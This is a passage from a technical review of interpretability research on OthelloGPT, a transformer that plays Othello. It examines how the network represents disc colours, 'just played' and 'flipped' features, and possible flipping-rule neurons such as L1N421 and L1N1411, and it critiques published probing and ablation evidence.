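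Black made the moves at positions 16 and 18, three steps and one step before position 19, so a "mine" head reads both. Suppose it gives them illustrative weights of 0.2 and 0.3, respectively. Without extra weight on flips, the wrong draft at position 18 contributes +0.3 and the right one at position 16 contributes −0.2, so the head writes "yours". With β = 2, position 16 contributes −0.6, and the head writes "mine".

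In Maar's account, D3 can't be white because Black flipped it at position 16. This is a good guess but not certain, since White could have flipped it back at position 17. In that case, a "yours" head would have found the more recent flip, which is evidence that D3 is white.

After attention sets D3 to "mine", the layer 1 MLP marks it as flipped and changes it to "yours", which is correct because White's move at position 19 captures it. D3 already had the right label for the new board before this, and attention replaced it with the right label for the old board. A probe scored against the new board would count attention's change as a mistake, although it provided the input the MLP needed to compute the flip.

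### How much of attention the circuit explains

Maar tested the idea on 64,000 games. He reduced the residual stream to the directions for "flipped", "mine" and "yours" plus the average residual stream, and passed only this part through the attention layer. He then used the linear probes to read the disc colour on each occupied square, both from this result and from the real attention output, and compared the two.

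The two agreed on 81.8% of discs. Agreement depended heavily on the layer, the point in the game and whether the square was on the rim, and it reached 97% for some combinations. With the flipped direction alone, agreement was 76.8%. Maar recalls that this version never reached very high agreement, which is why he named the circuit after the previous colour rather than the last flip.

These figures measure agreement with the network's own attention output, not how often the draft is correct. Random guessing would agree about half the time, since there are only two possible colours. The figures may also overstate how well the circuit works. If Maar kept the three directions for all 64 squares, he kept up to 193 of the 512 dimensions, and a random selection of that many dimensions might also preserve much of the attention output. He doesn't report that comparison. However, he forgot to include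 the direction for a newly placed disc, which may have lowered the score.

In the weights, the heads' effects on the colour directions largely matched Maar's predictions, but some of their effects on the flipped direction did not. Different heads also seem to handle different regions of the board. Maar concludes that the circuit is meaningful but only a rough approximation, and that the network does something more complicated.

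### The previous board on a smaller network

If the network first assembled the old board and then applied the latest flips, the old board should be readable from the residual stream. It is, at least in a smaller network trained on 2 million random games of 6 × 6 Othello. This network has eight layers, a residual stream of 256 numbers and about 6 million parameters, and its top prediction is legal 99.97% of the time. Separate linear probes can read the current board, the previous board and the discs captured by the latest move. Seen by the player about to move, the three are related as follows:

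| Square before the move | Latest move | Square after the move |
|---|---|---|
| yours | cannot capture it | yours |
| mine | captures it | yours |
| mine | does not capture it | mine |
| empty | played on it | yours |
| empty | played elsewhere | empty |

The probes for the previous board are almost as accurate as those for the current one, but this doesn't show that the network stores the old board separately. If "yours" counts as +1, "mine" as −1 and "empty" as 0, the current board equals the previous board plus twice the captured discs plus the new disc. A linear probe can add and subtract directions, so it can recover the old board from a stream that contains only the current board, the captures and the latest move.

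Empty squares become readable first, after a single attention step. Colours take longer, and the accuracy of probes for the current board levels off after about five layers, whereas applying the table move by move would take 31. If a separate stage completed the old board first, probes for the previous board should be more accurate than those for the current board in the early layers. They are slightly less accurate overall, which gives no sign of such a stage, although an overall comparison could hide a short one.

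The network seems to start with a rough estimate of which discs a move captures. Even before the first layer, the encoding of a move favours "yours" on squares where that move might capture a disc. The encoding also reflects some of the geometry. For example, a move diagonally next to a corner can never capture the corner disc, and the encoding does not favour "yours" on the corner, even though the two discs often end up the same colour. The layers could then correct the estimate as more of the board becomes available. In the full-size network, too, the flipped feature becomes clearer over the same layers as the board.

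An MLP layer in the middle of the network therefore probably receives a mixture of the old board and the new one, with the latest flips present on some lines but not others. A neuron that detects a run of "mine" discs can respond only where the flips are missing, so the true board alone can't predict whether it will fire.

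## The "just played" and "flipped" features

To finish updating a partly updated board, an MLP layer needs the position of the new disc, and information about which discs have already been flipped may also help. The disc colours alone don't provide either, but researchers have found both in the residual stream. A just-played feature is a direction or unit that is active when the latest move was on a particular square. A flipped feature is active when the latest move flipped a particular disc.

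### How they differ from "occupied" and "yours"

The disc just played is always "yours", and so is every flipped disc, but the mover's older discs are "yours" too. If *Y* is the set of "yours" squares after move *t*, then

$$Y_t=\{p_t\}\cup F_t\cup R_t$$

where *p* is the square of the latest move, *F* the discs it flipped and *R* the mover's older discs. No square belongs to more than one of these. The opening in which Black plays C3 and White replies with C4 has an example of each:

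| Square after White's C4 | Occupied | "Yours" | Just played | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| D4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| E4 | yes | yes | no | no |
| D3 | yes | no | no | no |
| C5 | no | no | no | no |

D3 does not count as flipped here, although Black flipped it one move earlier, because the feature covers only the latest move.

Most "yours" discs were neither just played nor just flipped. The board holds 34 discs on average over the 59 moves the network can take as input. Each move adds one disc for the mover and flips 2.2 on average, which raises the mover's lead by 5.4. Because the players take turns, the player who has just moved is ahead by about half of that and has about 18 discs. One of these was just played, about two were just flipped, and the other 15 are older.

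Even the full board and the latest move together don't determine which discs flipped. Suppose the latest move was F5, and E4, D3 and C2 are all "yours" afterwards. The move may have flipped E4 and D3, or only E4, or neither if E4 already belonged to the mover and the move captured discs along another line. So a record of the flips contains information about the previous board that the new board lacks.

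### Reading the latest move

The just-played feature needs no computation, because the residual stream starts as the vector for the latest move plus the vector for its place in the sequence:

$$x_t^0 = e(m_t) + q(t)$$

The 60 possible moves and 59 positions give 119 vectors in a space of 512 dimensions. If these vectors are linearly independent, every playable square has a direction whose dot product with the stream is 1 when that square is the latest move and 0 otherwise. The layer 0 MLP can read this directly if the attention step before it doesn't cancel the signal.

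Occupied squares, by contrast, become readable only after the first attention step. Before it, the probe of Nanda and colleagues distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with only 76.8% accuracy. They passed each move's vector through the first layer's attention heads and compared the result with the direction for "this square is empty". The average cosine similarity was −0.862, so the heads turn "the move was A4" at an earlier position into something close to "A4 is not empty" at the current one.

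Singh and colleagues don't report how they trained their just-played probes or how accurate the probes are, although they report both for their board probe. High accuracy would be unsurprising, because the information about the latest move is there from the start. The choice of direction matters more, because they use it to find neurons that read the latest move. There are so many spare dimensions that many different directions can separate the 60 moves perfectly, and some may be more similar to a given neuron's weights than others. A close match between a probe's direction and a neuron's weights is therefore good evidence that the neuron reads the latest move, but a poor match is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

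Researchers have also found current-move features without specifying them in advance. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) applies sparse dictionary learning to a smaller Othello network with six layers and 1.2 million parameters. This method approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Many of the directions in the first attention and MLP layers respond to a move on one particular square, and similar ones appear in the next three MLP layers.

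Some features in the first MLP layer combine the move with a flip. One is active when A4 is the latest move and B4 has flipped, another when a move at C1 has flipped C2, and a third when a move at C1 has flipped D2. (The source diagram has row A at the bottom, so the piece described as above A4 is B4.) Each feature covers one played square and one direction, as does each of the 304 crude rules that an MLP could start with. But the descriptions cover only when the features are active, not whether the layer checks for an anchor.

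### Swapping one move for another

The best evidence that a network uses a just-played signal is a single intervention in Zhang's *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026). The network has six layers and plays on a 6 × 6 board. Zhang replaced its MLP layers, one at a time, with transcoders, which are wider substitutes trained so that only a few units are active at once. The layer 0 transcoder has 8,192 units, about 14 of which are active on an average move.

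At move 15 of one game, Black played square 32 (F2). One transcoder unit is active when the latest move is 32, and another when it is 18 (D0). Zhang swapped their activations. The probability of the moves legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the one move legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. Seven moves would be legal after 18, so a perfect prediction would give each 14.3%.

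Zhang lists the whole game, and replaying it shows that these changes depend on flips. Black's F2 flips E2 and E3, while D0 would have flipped D1.

| White's reply | After F2 | After D0 |
|---|---|---|
| D5 (23) | legal, captures D4, D3 and D2 against D1 | illegal, since D1 is now black |
| F1 (31) | legal, captures E1 against D1 and F2 against F3 | illegal, since D1 is black and F2 is empty |
| C5 (17) | illegal, since D4, E3 and F2 are all black | legal, captures D4 against E3 |

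If the network's predictions followed its board here, the swap moved one disc and also made the network treat E3 as unflipped and D1 as flipped. That would mean the flip calculation uses the just-played signal. The swap left the original vector for move 32 in the residual stream, so later layers seem to rely more on what the first MLP layer writes about the latest move than on that vector.

This result comes from one move in one game, and the units belong to a transcoder rather than to the original MLP. Zhang changed both units at once, so the effect of each is unknown. The starting figure of 12.7% is odd. Eight moves are legal after 32 moves, so D5 and F1 should have a combined probability of 25%. Either 12.7% is the average for the two moves, or the network had given one of them almost no probability.

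### Reading which discs flipped

Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes in 2023 to classify each square as flipped or not flipped by the latest move. Only about 3.4% of squares flip on an average move, so a probe that always answered "not flipped" would be right 96.6% of the time. They therefore report F1 scores, which ignore the squares that a probe correctly leaves unmarked:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

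Here *TP* is the number of flipped discs the probe finds, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of flipped discs it misses. The last column of the table below converts the scores into missed flips, assuming 2.2 flips per move and as many false alarms as misses.

| Measured after | F1 (%) | Flips missed per move (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 74.76 | 0.56 |
| Layer 1 | 85.75 | 0.31 |
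| Layer 2 | 91.62 | 0.18 |
| Layer 3 | 94.82 | 0.11 |
| Layer 4 | 96.44 | 0.08 |
| Layer 5 | 97.13 | 0.06 |
| Layer 6 | 96.82 | 0.07 |
| Layer 7 | 96.3 | 0.08 |

These columns, which the paper labels *x*⁰ to *x*⁷, must refer to the end of each layer, although *x*⁰ in the paper's equations is the stream before layer 0. The board probe scores 90.9% in the *x*⁰ column, and before the first attention step the network can't even tell empty squares from occupied ones that well.

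Layers 1 to 3 each remove about 40% of the remaining error. This gradual improvement could come from walking along the ray, or from every layer applying the same rules to a more accurate estimate of the board than the previous layer had. Separate scores for short and long runs would help distinguish these explanations.

After layer 0, the estimate makes about 1.1 errors per move, counting misses and false alarms, while the board probe gets about 5.8 squares wrong. Most of the probe's mistakes at this layer therefore seem to involve older discs rather than the latest flips.

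Part of the F1 score might not come from a separate flipped feature. Marking every "yours" disc as flipped would give an F1 of only about 21%, but a linear probe can also add up other directions. For example, it could mark D4 as flipped whenever D4 is "yours" and a neighbouring square is the latest move. That rule would often be right, even if the stream held no record of flips.

The flipped probe needs a baseline like the one *How High Is 0.6?* provides for the board probe. A linear probe given the exact current board and the latest move would be suitable. It could not reach 100%, because the board and the move don't determine which discs were flipped, but nobody seems to have published how close it gets.

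He and colleagues traced one flip back to its inputs in their smaller network. White had just played B4, which flipped Black's disc on C3 because it lay between B4 and White's disc on D2. A feature in the layer 1 MLP already represented C3 as White's. To find its causes, they fixed each neuron's gate (the factor by which GELU multiplies its input) at its actual value. This makes the MLP linear, so its output splits into contributions from its inputs. The three largest contributions came from layer 0 attention features for the discs that the last three moves had placed on D2, C3 and B4.

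They conclude that the MLP acts as an AND gate. That is plausible, but three positive contributions don't prove it, because a neuron that needed only two of the three inputs could show the same pattern. To establish an AND, they would have to remove each input in turn and check that the feature switches off each time. The case is also an easy one, since before this move all three discs still had their original colours.

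### Subtracting the flipped direction

To test whether the network uses its flipped feature, Nanda and colleagues subtracted the flipped direction for one square, whose disc the latest move had flipped, from the residual stream. They counted errors as in their colour edits, but against the legal moves on a board where that disc had not flipped. The edited network made 0.486 errors per position, compared with 1.686 for the unedited network.

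After the opening moves C3 and C4, the only "flipped" feature to subtract would be the one for D4. On the real board, Black can now play B5, C5, D5, E5 or F5. If D4 had stayed black, D5 would no longer be legal, but B4 and F4 would be. A successful edit should therefore lower the model's score for D5 and raise its scores for B4 and F4.

But changing D4 from "yours" to "mine" would produce exactly the same legal moves. The experiment can't distinguish removing a flip signal from recolouring the disc, and there is good reason to suspect some recolouring. Every flipped disc is "yours", compared with only about 26% of the squares that did not flip (on the averages above). A probe for flips can therefore improve its score by including some of the "yours" direction. Let *b* be a vector of length 1 that points from "mine" to "yours" for a given square. The flipped direction *f* for that square then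 splits into two parts:

$$f=(f\cdot b)\,b+f_\perp$$

Subtracting *f* also subtracts its component along *b*, which makes the disc look less like "yours". When Maar plotted what attention heads write after reading the flipped direction, he first made that direction orthogonal to "yours" to remove the overlap. He doesn't report how large the overlap was.

The size of the effect is also inconclusive. Subtracting the flipped direction removed 71% of the errors, while editing the colour directly removed 96% in the main experiment. Either a weak recolouring or a real flip signal would produce a result like this, provided that, in the second case, later layers recomputed part of what the edit removed.

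Separate edits with the two parts of *f*, and an edit to a disc that didn't flip, could settle it:

| Edit | If the edit only recolours | If the network uses a separate flip signal |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract only *f*⊥ from a flipped disc | errors stay near 1.686 | errors fall |
| Subtract only the part along *b* | errors fall to about 0.486 | errors fall less |
| Subtract all of *f* from an older "yours" disc | the disc acts as "mine" | the disc changes less |

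For the first edit, *f*⊥ should be orthogonal to the board directions for every square, not just the edited one. The colour probe should then give the same reading immediately before and after the edit. If the reading changed to "mine" a few layers later, those layers would have used the flip signal to compute the disc's colour.

Nobody seems to have published these controls. Nanda and colleagues compared their edit only with the unedited network. When Singh and colleagues removed the board directions from the stream, they retrained only a board probe. Retraining a flipped probe in the same way would be a simple first check. If its F1 score stayed high, the stream would hold a record of flips outside the board directions, although the network might not use it. Zhang switched off a layer 1 unit whose rule includes information about flips, and this changed the predictions. But the rule also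 covers past moves and disc colours, so the result can't be attributed to the flips. Cao and colleagues, who probed the network for violations of the rules, leave causal tests to future work.

### What a separate flip signal could be for

If the network keeps a separate record, attention at later moves likely uses it, as in Maar's previous-colour circuit. The subtraction experiment doesn't test this, because it measures only the prediction at the same move.

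A flip signal could also help later layers at the same move finish an incomplete update. Suppose F5 is the latest move, and the draft board has E4 as "yours", D3 as "mine" and C2 as "yours". If E4 was already the mover's disc before this move, nothing on this diagonal flips, because a capture can't skip over the mover's own discs. If E4 flipped on this move, the captured run continues through it to C2, so D3 must flip too. The colours and the latest move are the same in both cases, so a neuron can respond differently to them only if something marks E4 as flipped.

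It is also possible that the direction is only a byproduct of the neurons that flip discs. A neuron that fires only when D4 flips adds its output weights to the stream only on those moves, so a probe can learn to detect that output whether or not a later layer reads it.

At least some neurons that respond to flips, however, do more than change the disc's colour, or do something different altogether. Singh and colleagues looked at the four neurons whose activity best matched "G2 was flipped". Two of them write that G2 is now "yours", but the other two write something else related to G2.

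Illegal moves would be a useful test of how reliable the "flipped" signal is. A move to an empty square is illegal if it flips no discs, and the training data contained no such moves. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes on the residual stream after layer 5 can distinguish these moves from legal ones. Missing flip signals might be part of the reason, but Cao and colleagues don't report what a probe for the "flipped" feature shows after such a move. If the probe still marked neighbouring discs as flipped, the network would probably be using rules that check only part of the line.

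## Two neurons that look like flipping rules

Finding the just-played and flipped features in the residual stream doesn't show which neurons turn a move into a change of colour. Researchers have described two neurons in layer 1 that seem to do this. L1N421 responds to a move on A4 and pushes the three squares below it towards "yours". L1N1411 responds to a new disc at the lower end of the diagonal from C2 to H7 and flips D3. L1N421 applies a rough rule about which squares are occupied. L1N1411 looks much more like the real flipping rule, but there is less evidence for it.

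### L1N421 and the column below A4

The rule for L1N421 comes from *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024). If A4 was the latest move and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" ("theirs" in the original). The evidence is in a linked case study, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, which starts with one square in one game.

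Just after the sixth move of the game, the probe for C4 gives "mine" and "yours" about the same probability at the end of layer 0 and correctly gives "yours" at the end of layer 1. Nearly all of this shift comes from the layer 1 MLP, and L1N421 accounts for about 37% of it. Two other neurons, L1N1845 and L1N865, together account for another 30%. They also fire rarely and push several squares below A4 towards "yours", so the network has at least three overlapping rules for this column.

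To find out why L1N421 fired, the case study split the neuron's input in the same way. The table compares the result with that from a second game, in which B4 was still empty when a player moved to A4. The values exclude the neuron's own constant.

| Source of input to L1N421 | Game 0: B4 and C4 occupied | Game 11: B4 empty |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding of the move and its position | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Layer 0 attention | 1.50 | 0.20 |
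| Layer 0 MLP | 1.12 | −0.58 |
| Layer 1 attention | −0.08 | −0.31 |
| Total | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Does the neuron fire? | yes | no |

In game 0, most of the layer 0 MLP's contribution comes from a single neuron, L0N260, which fires when the latest move was A4. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a companion to the case study, found what seems to be exactly one move detector for each of the 60 playable squares, such as L0N1442 for B3 and L0N1198 for B5. For each move in one game, it identified the neuron that contributed most against "this square is empty", requiring a contribution more than 100 times the layer's average. In a manual check of 20 games, the same neurons responded to the same squares. The move's own encoding activates these neurons, with no visible role for attention, so each detector is a single-neuron just-played feature.

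The move to A4 reaches L1N421 by two routes, directly from the encoding and through L0N260. Together they supply 2.12 of the 3.62 that entered from layer 0, or about 60%. Since L1N421 supplied 37% of the shift on C4, about 22% of that shift (0.6 × 0.37) traces back to the move on A4. The case study reports 20–25%.

### How the network checks that B4 is occupied

In game 11, L0N260 fires as before, but a second layer 0 neuron, L0N377, sends L1N421 an even larger negative signal. L0N377 fires in five of the 50 test games, the five in which a player moved to A4 before anyone had played on B4.

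The move to A4 contributes about the same input to L0N377 in both games. The difference comes from three attention heads in layer 0, numbered 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. If someone played on B4 earlier in the game, these heads carry a large negative signal from that position to the current one, and L0N377 stays silent. If nobody did, there is no such signal, so L0N377 fires and suppresses L1N421. The heads' attention patterns are nearly the same in every game, and only what they read at the earlier positions changes. As logic, the circuit is roughly

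$$\text{L0N377}=[\text{A4 just played}]\ \wedge\ \neg[\text{B4 played earlier}]$$

$$\text{L1N421}=[\text{A4 just played}]\ \wedge\ \neg\,\text{L0N377}\ \wedge\ [\text{C4 occupied}]$$

The choice of heads fits a check for occupancy. Nanda and colleagues list five heads in the first layer that attend to only one player's moves. They seem to count heads from 1, since their list includes a head 8, so in the numbering used here the five are 0.0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7. That leaves exactly 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. A square is occupied whoever played on it, so heads that don't sort moves by player are the natural ones to report it. (The companion note's summary lists 0.5 among the one-player heads, but its discussion of the attention patterns names 0.6 instead.)

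L0N377 probably isn't the only reason L1N421 stays inactive in game 11. The input from layer 0 is 2.84 lower in game 11 than in game 0. The MLP accounts for 1.70 of this drop and the attention layer's direct contribution for 1.30, while the encoding's contribution rises slightly. The case study found that the attention contribution in game 0 was spread about equally across the heads, but didn't try to interpret it. This contribution might be a second, direct signal that B4 and C4 are occupied. But the two moves are the sixth and the 29th of their games, so other differences between the boards could also explain the drop.

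Nobody has traced how the network checks C4. The case study presumes that a similar mechanism exists in layers 0 and 1.

### Where the rule goes wrong

Under the real flipping rule, a move to A4 flips discs in this column only if B4 holds an opponent disc and the run starting there ends at an anchor. L1N421 checks neither the colour of the run nor the anchor, but its two conditions ensure that the column has no gap between A4 and D4, because D4 is a centre square and always holds a disc.

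The next table shows what happens under the rules of Othello for every combination of colours on the three squares. Its labels are from before the network updates the board, so "mine" is a disc the move could capture and "yours" is a disc the mover already had.

| B4, C4, D4 before the update | Flips in this column | Squares L1N421 pushes the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| yours, yours, yours | none | none |
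| mine, yours, yours | B4 | none |
| mine, mine, yours | B4, C4 | none |
| mine, mine, mine, with an anchor below | B4, C4, D4 and any further discs in the run | none |
| mine, mine, mine, without an anchor | none | B4, C4, D4 |
| yours, yours, mine | none | D4 |
| mine, yours, mine | B4 | D4 |
| yours, mine, yours | none | C4 |
| yours, mine, mine | none | C4, D4 |

The first row shows that L1N421 is not really a flip detector. It can be correct for all three colours even when nothing in the column has flipped, because discs that were already "yours" should stay "yours".

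In 13 of the case study's 50 games, B4 or C4 did not end up as "yours" after the move to A4. In six of them, B4 or C4 was empty, and L1N421 did not fire. In the other seven, both squares were occupied but at least one was still "mine", and the neuron fired anyway. Later layers corrected the colours in all seven.

These misfires are the kinds the table predicts. In five games C4 was "mine" and B4 was not. B4 must then have belonged to the mover before the move, so a check on B4's colour would have prevented the mistake. In the other two games both squares were "mine", so the run had no anchor. D4 must also have been "mine", or it would have been the anchor, so the neuron pushed all three squares the wrong way. B4 never stayed "mine" without C4, because C4 would then have anchored it.

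A4 seems to have been played in all 50 games, so the neuron fired in 44. B4 was "yours" in 42 of these (95%) and C4 in 37 (84%), compared with about 53% of all discs on an average board. The rule is therefore useful despite its missing conditions. The case study doesn't give the same count for D4.

The evidence that B4 must be occupied is stronger than the evidence that C4 must be. In five games B4 was empty and the neuron did not activate, and a mechanism for this has been traced. Only one such game supports the C4 condition, and no mechanism has been traced for it.

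Singh and colleagues repeat the rule with its occupancy conditions. Cao and colleagues instead describe the circuit as a circuit for the flanking rule, in which the neuron fires after a flanking move and flips the opponent's discs. Their description goes further than the case study. In all seven of the neuron's misfires, A4 flanked nothing in this column.

The rule also covers only one place on the board. Lin and colleagues report that it doesn't generalise to translations, as expected of an MLP. The case study conjectures that the network has very many rules of this kind. One way to look for them is to use the game's symmetry. The starting position looks the same after a half turn or a reflection in either long diagonal, which move A4 to H3, E0 and D7 respectively. In random games, a rule for the column below A4 is exactly as useful as the matching rule for the three squares leading inward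 from H3, E0 or D7. If training reliably finds such rules, L1N421 should have three close counterparts.

### Why a neuron might check occupancy instead of colour

The case study doesn't explain why L1N421 ignores colour. A likely reason is that information about occupancy becomes reliable earlier in the network than information about colour. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the first attention step, but their full board probe still got about 5.8 of the 64 squares wrong at the end of layer 0. Mistakes about emptiness should account for less than one of those, which leaves about five wrong colours among an average of 34 discs, or about 15%.

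An exact neuron in layer 1 for the run B4 and C4, with D4 as the anchor, needs three correct colours. If each is wrong 15% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right about 61% of the time. Two occupancy readings that are each 98.9% accurate are both right about 98% of the time. The comparison is rough because the board probe is scored on the board after the flips, while the neuron would need the colours from before them. It still shows how a cruder rule could do better in an early layer than an exact rule with unreliable inputs.

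The 6 × 6 network described earlier follows the same order. *othello gpt 1* (2025) reports that a probe for empty squares reaches 99.99% accuracy after the attention step of layer 1, and a probe for the colour of occupied squares reaches 99.1% after the attention step of layer 5.

It is also possible that colour affects L1N421, but too little to switch it off. The case study does not record how strongly the neuron fired in the seven misfires. If its activation was weaker in those games, the neuron's rule would be closer to the real one than the on-off description suggests.

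### L1N1411 and the diagonal from C2

The second neuron, L1N1411, comes from Maar's example of his previous-colour circuit, in which the layer 1 MLP marks D3 as flipped and "yours". Using direct attribution, he found that the MLP's contribution to "D3 is flipped" came from this neuron.

He then projected the neuron's input and output weights onto the probe directions to infer its rule. From the input weights, he concluded that L1N1411 seems to activate when the new disc is on F5, G6 or H7 and the move flips the discs between it and C2, which is already "yours".

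The board's geometry makes this reading more convincing. Going down and to the right from C2, the squares are D3, E4, F5, G6 and H7. D3 is next to the anchor, so it can't be the new disc, and E4 is a centre square, where nobody can play. F5, G6 and H7 are therefore the only squares from which a player can capture discs against C2 in this direction. They give runs of two, three and four discs, and L1N1411 appears to cover all three patterns. It also includes the anchor and the anchor's colour, which makes it much closer than L1N421 to looking up a whole pattern along a ray.

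D3 and E4 belong to all three runs, so a neuron that handles the whole ray should flip E4 as well. Maar reports only the neuron's effect on D3.

The list of squares also doesn't show how the neuron combines them. A neuron that gave equal weight to a new disc on F5, G6 or H7 could misfire when the mover plays G6 while F5 is empty. The exact pooled neuron constructed earlier avoids this with weights that fall from F5 to H7. A similar decline in L1N1411's weights, rather than equal weights, would suggest that it checks the squares in between, though its constant would matter too.

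### Comparing the two rules

| | L1N421 | L1N1411 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest move | A4 | F5, G6 or H7 |
| Conditions on the line | B4 and C4 occupied | discs to flip between the new disc and C2 |
| Anchor | not checked | C2 "yours" |
| Missing or uncertain | colour of the run | whether a gap or one of the mover's own discs switches it off |
| Squares written | B4, C4 and D4 "yours" | D3 "flipped" and "yours"; no report on E4 |
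| How the rule was found | inputs traced to earlier neurons and heads | input and output weights compared with probe directions |
| Games checked | 50 for firing, two of them traced in detail | one position |
| Ablation | none reported | one example |

L1N421 looks like one of the crude early rules that later layers would have to correct, and L1N1411 looks like a lookup neuron that covers several starting squares. If both descriptions are right, the network uses both methods in layer 1.

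This also complicates the explanation that colours arrive too late for L1N421, because L1N1411 seems to use colours in the same layer. The two neurons may draw on different sources. In game 0, L1N421 received almost nothing from layer 1's attention and depended on the output of layer 0. In Maar's example, layer 1's attention had just changed D3 from "yours" to "mine", the colour a neuron needs as input before it can flip the disc. A layer 1 neuron can therefore use either the rough information from layer 0 or the colours that layer 1's attention has just supplied. Neither study compares how reliable those colours are on the diagonal from C2 and in the column below A4.

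### What one traced example can show

A single example can show that the network contains a certain kind of neuron and suggest how it works, but not how often it gives the right answer. The case study's first hypothesis about L1N421, based on game 0, was simply that a move to A4 pushes the column below it towards "yours". That rule fitted game 0 perfectly. The conditions on B4 and C4, and the lack of any effective check on colour, became apparent only from games in which the column did not turn "yours".

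The case study uses C4 because it was the earliest move in game 0 at which the network nearly changed its answer between layers. Few discs are on the board after six moves, so few rules can apply at once. Later in the game, more neurons may contribute to the same disc, and each neuron's share may be smaller than 37%.

The percentages also don't show which inputs L1N421 needs in order to fire. L0N377 contributes almost nothing in game 0 because it is inactive, yet L1N421 might not have fired if L0N377 had been active. Similarly, 60% of the input traces to A4, but the neuron may still need the other 40%. If a neuron fires only when several conditions hold together, each can be necessary, whatever its share of the input. Switching off one input at a time would show which ones the neuron needs, but the case study doesn't report doing this, or switching off L1N421 itself.

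For L1N1411, Maar did test his example by mean-ablating the neurons he had not assigned to the matching rule, and the result was still as expected. This suggests the remaining neurons were enough to flip D3 in that position. It doesn't show that they are necessary or that they would be enough in another game.

Another problem is that one neuron can have several unrelated functions, which Zhang argues is largely why rules fitted to single neurons are only approximate. The 50 games reduce this problem somewhat for L1N421 because they show both when it fires and when it doesn't, but Maar's example shows only one case of L1N1411 firing.

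The test that found the gaps in L1N421's rule would also work for L1N1411. It would sort games with moves to F5, G6 and H7 by the colour of C2 and by whether the discs between C2 and the new disc form an unbroken run. A true lookup neuron should not fire when C2 is empty or "mine", or when G6 is the new disc and F5 is empty. If L1N1411 fires in those cases, it implements another approximate rule, with more conditions than L1N421's.

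## Do rule-like neurons account for flipping?

L1N421 and L1N1411 show that a single neuron can behave much like a flipping rule, but the network has more than 16,000 neurons, and two examples are weak evidence about the rest. In 2025, Maar found that neurons of this kind were not enough to reproduce the network's flips. Singh et al. and Zhang instead fitted decision trees to thousands of units. Many units followed simple rules, but fewer did in the layers that compute the board state.

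### Maar's ablation test

Each of Maar's rules consists of an anchor square that is "yours", a direction, and a number of "mine" discs from one to six. For example, the rule "C2, up and left, two discs" covers a move to F5 that captures E4 and D3. These three choices also determine where the new disc goes, so his rules correspond to the 1,036 patterns counted earlier, of which 960 can occur in play. L1N1411 appears to follow three of these rules.

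Maar's example of a rule is C2, up and left, with one disc. That would put the new disc on E4, a centre square where nobody can play. The example may be a slip, but it could also be valid, because Maar defines a rule as true or false of a residual stream rather than a board. If the residual stream holds a draft board with E4 already marked "yours" and D3 still marked "mine", one disc is left to flip.

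To assign neurons to rules, Maar used 10,000 games and compared each neuron's average activation when a rule was true with its average when the rule was false. Neuron *i* counted as following rule *r* if

$$\mathrm{mean}(a_i \mid r \text{ true})-\mathrm{mean}(a_i \mid r \text{ false})>0.17$$

The cut-off comes from the GELU function, whose lowest output is about −0.17. A difference above the cut-off was meant to indicate a neuron that is positive when the rule holds and negative otherwise. Most rules matched no neurons or only a handful, but some matched a great many, especially in later layers.

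For each move, Maar's program then determined which rules were true, kept the neurons assigned to those rules and mean-ablated all the others. After each layer, he compared the flipped probe's reading with its reading in the normal network. He scored only the discs whose reading in the normal network had changed, in either direction, since the previous layer. As a baseline, he mean-ablated every neuron, which can still get some discs right because attention can also change the reading.

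The rule neurons did no better than the baseline, except in later layers, where the method left many neurons in place. Maar writes that he had expected good results because he had seen many neurons with weights that looked like flipping rules, and had traced a flip to a single neuron in two randomly chosen situations. He says his code may contain a bug, since he tested it thoroughly only on the L1N1411 example, where the ablation worked.

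### What the failure rules out

The experiment tests whether the rule neurons are sufficient. It can't show that they are unnecessary, because a neuron can be essential to a flip without being able to produce it alone. In the case study of C4, L1N421 and two overlapping neurons supplied about 67% of the shift towards "yours". With only those three left, C4 would get about two thirds of the usual shift, which may or may not change the probe's prediction.

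He et al. found even more redundancy in their smaller network, although they trained it without dropout. The three largest contributors to one board feature made up only a small part of its activation, and most of the other contributors had the same or nearly the same meaning. That feature belongs to an attention layer, so the MLP layers may differ. But if they compute flips with similar redundancy, a handful of neurons per rule would not account for flipping, even if each neuron did what its rule describes.

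Mean ablation also puts the rule neurons at a disadvantage. Only about 3.4% of squares flip on an average move, so the average output of the ablated neurons mostly reflects positions in which a given disc doesn't flip. For example, if an ablated neuron pushes D3 towards "not flipped" with a strength of 2 in 90% of positions and is silent otherwise, including whenever D3 flips, its average push is 1.8. When D3 flips, mean ablation replaces the neuron's output of 0 with this 1.8, which the rule neurons then have to overcome.

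Maar's list contains only completed captures, so it leaves out neurons that suppress "flipped" in this way. Yet his score includes discs that a layer changes from "flipped" back to "not flipped". If misses and false alarms are equally common, as in the earlier estimates from the flipped probe's scores, half of the improvement from layer to layer comes from removing false flips. Neurons chosen because they are active when a capture is complete can't be expected to remove false flips.

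The list also has no rules based on occupancy, like the one L1N421 follows. L1N421 may still have passed the cut-off, because Maar's comparison doesn't hold the latest move fixed. Sixteen patterns start on A4. L1N421 fires after most moves to A4 and rarely after other moves, so its average activation should be higher whenever any of the 16 is true, including those along the top row. The same goes for L0N260, which detects only that A4 was just played. The method can't distinguish such neurons from one that checks a whole line.

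Maar says his definition could have been stricter. A neuron that averages 0.30 when a rule is true and 0.10 when it is false passes, although its average is positive in both cases. But a loose cut-off keeps too many neurons, which should have made it easier to beat the baseline, unless the extra neurons made the result worse. The cut-off can also be too strict. If a neuron activates only when a further condition is met, and reaches an activation of 1 in only a tenth of the positions where the rule is true, its average rises by about 0.1 and it is ablated.

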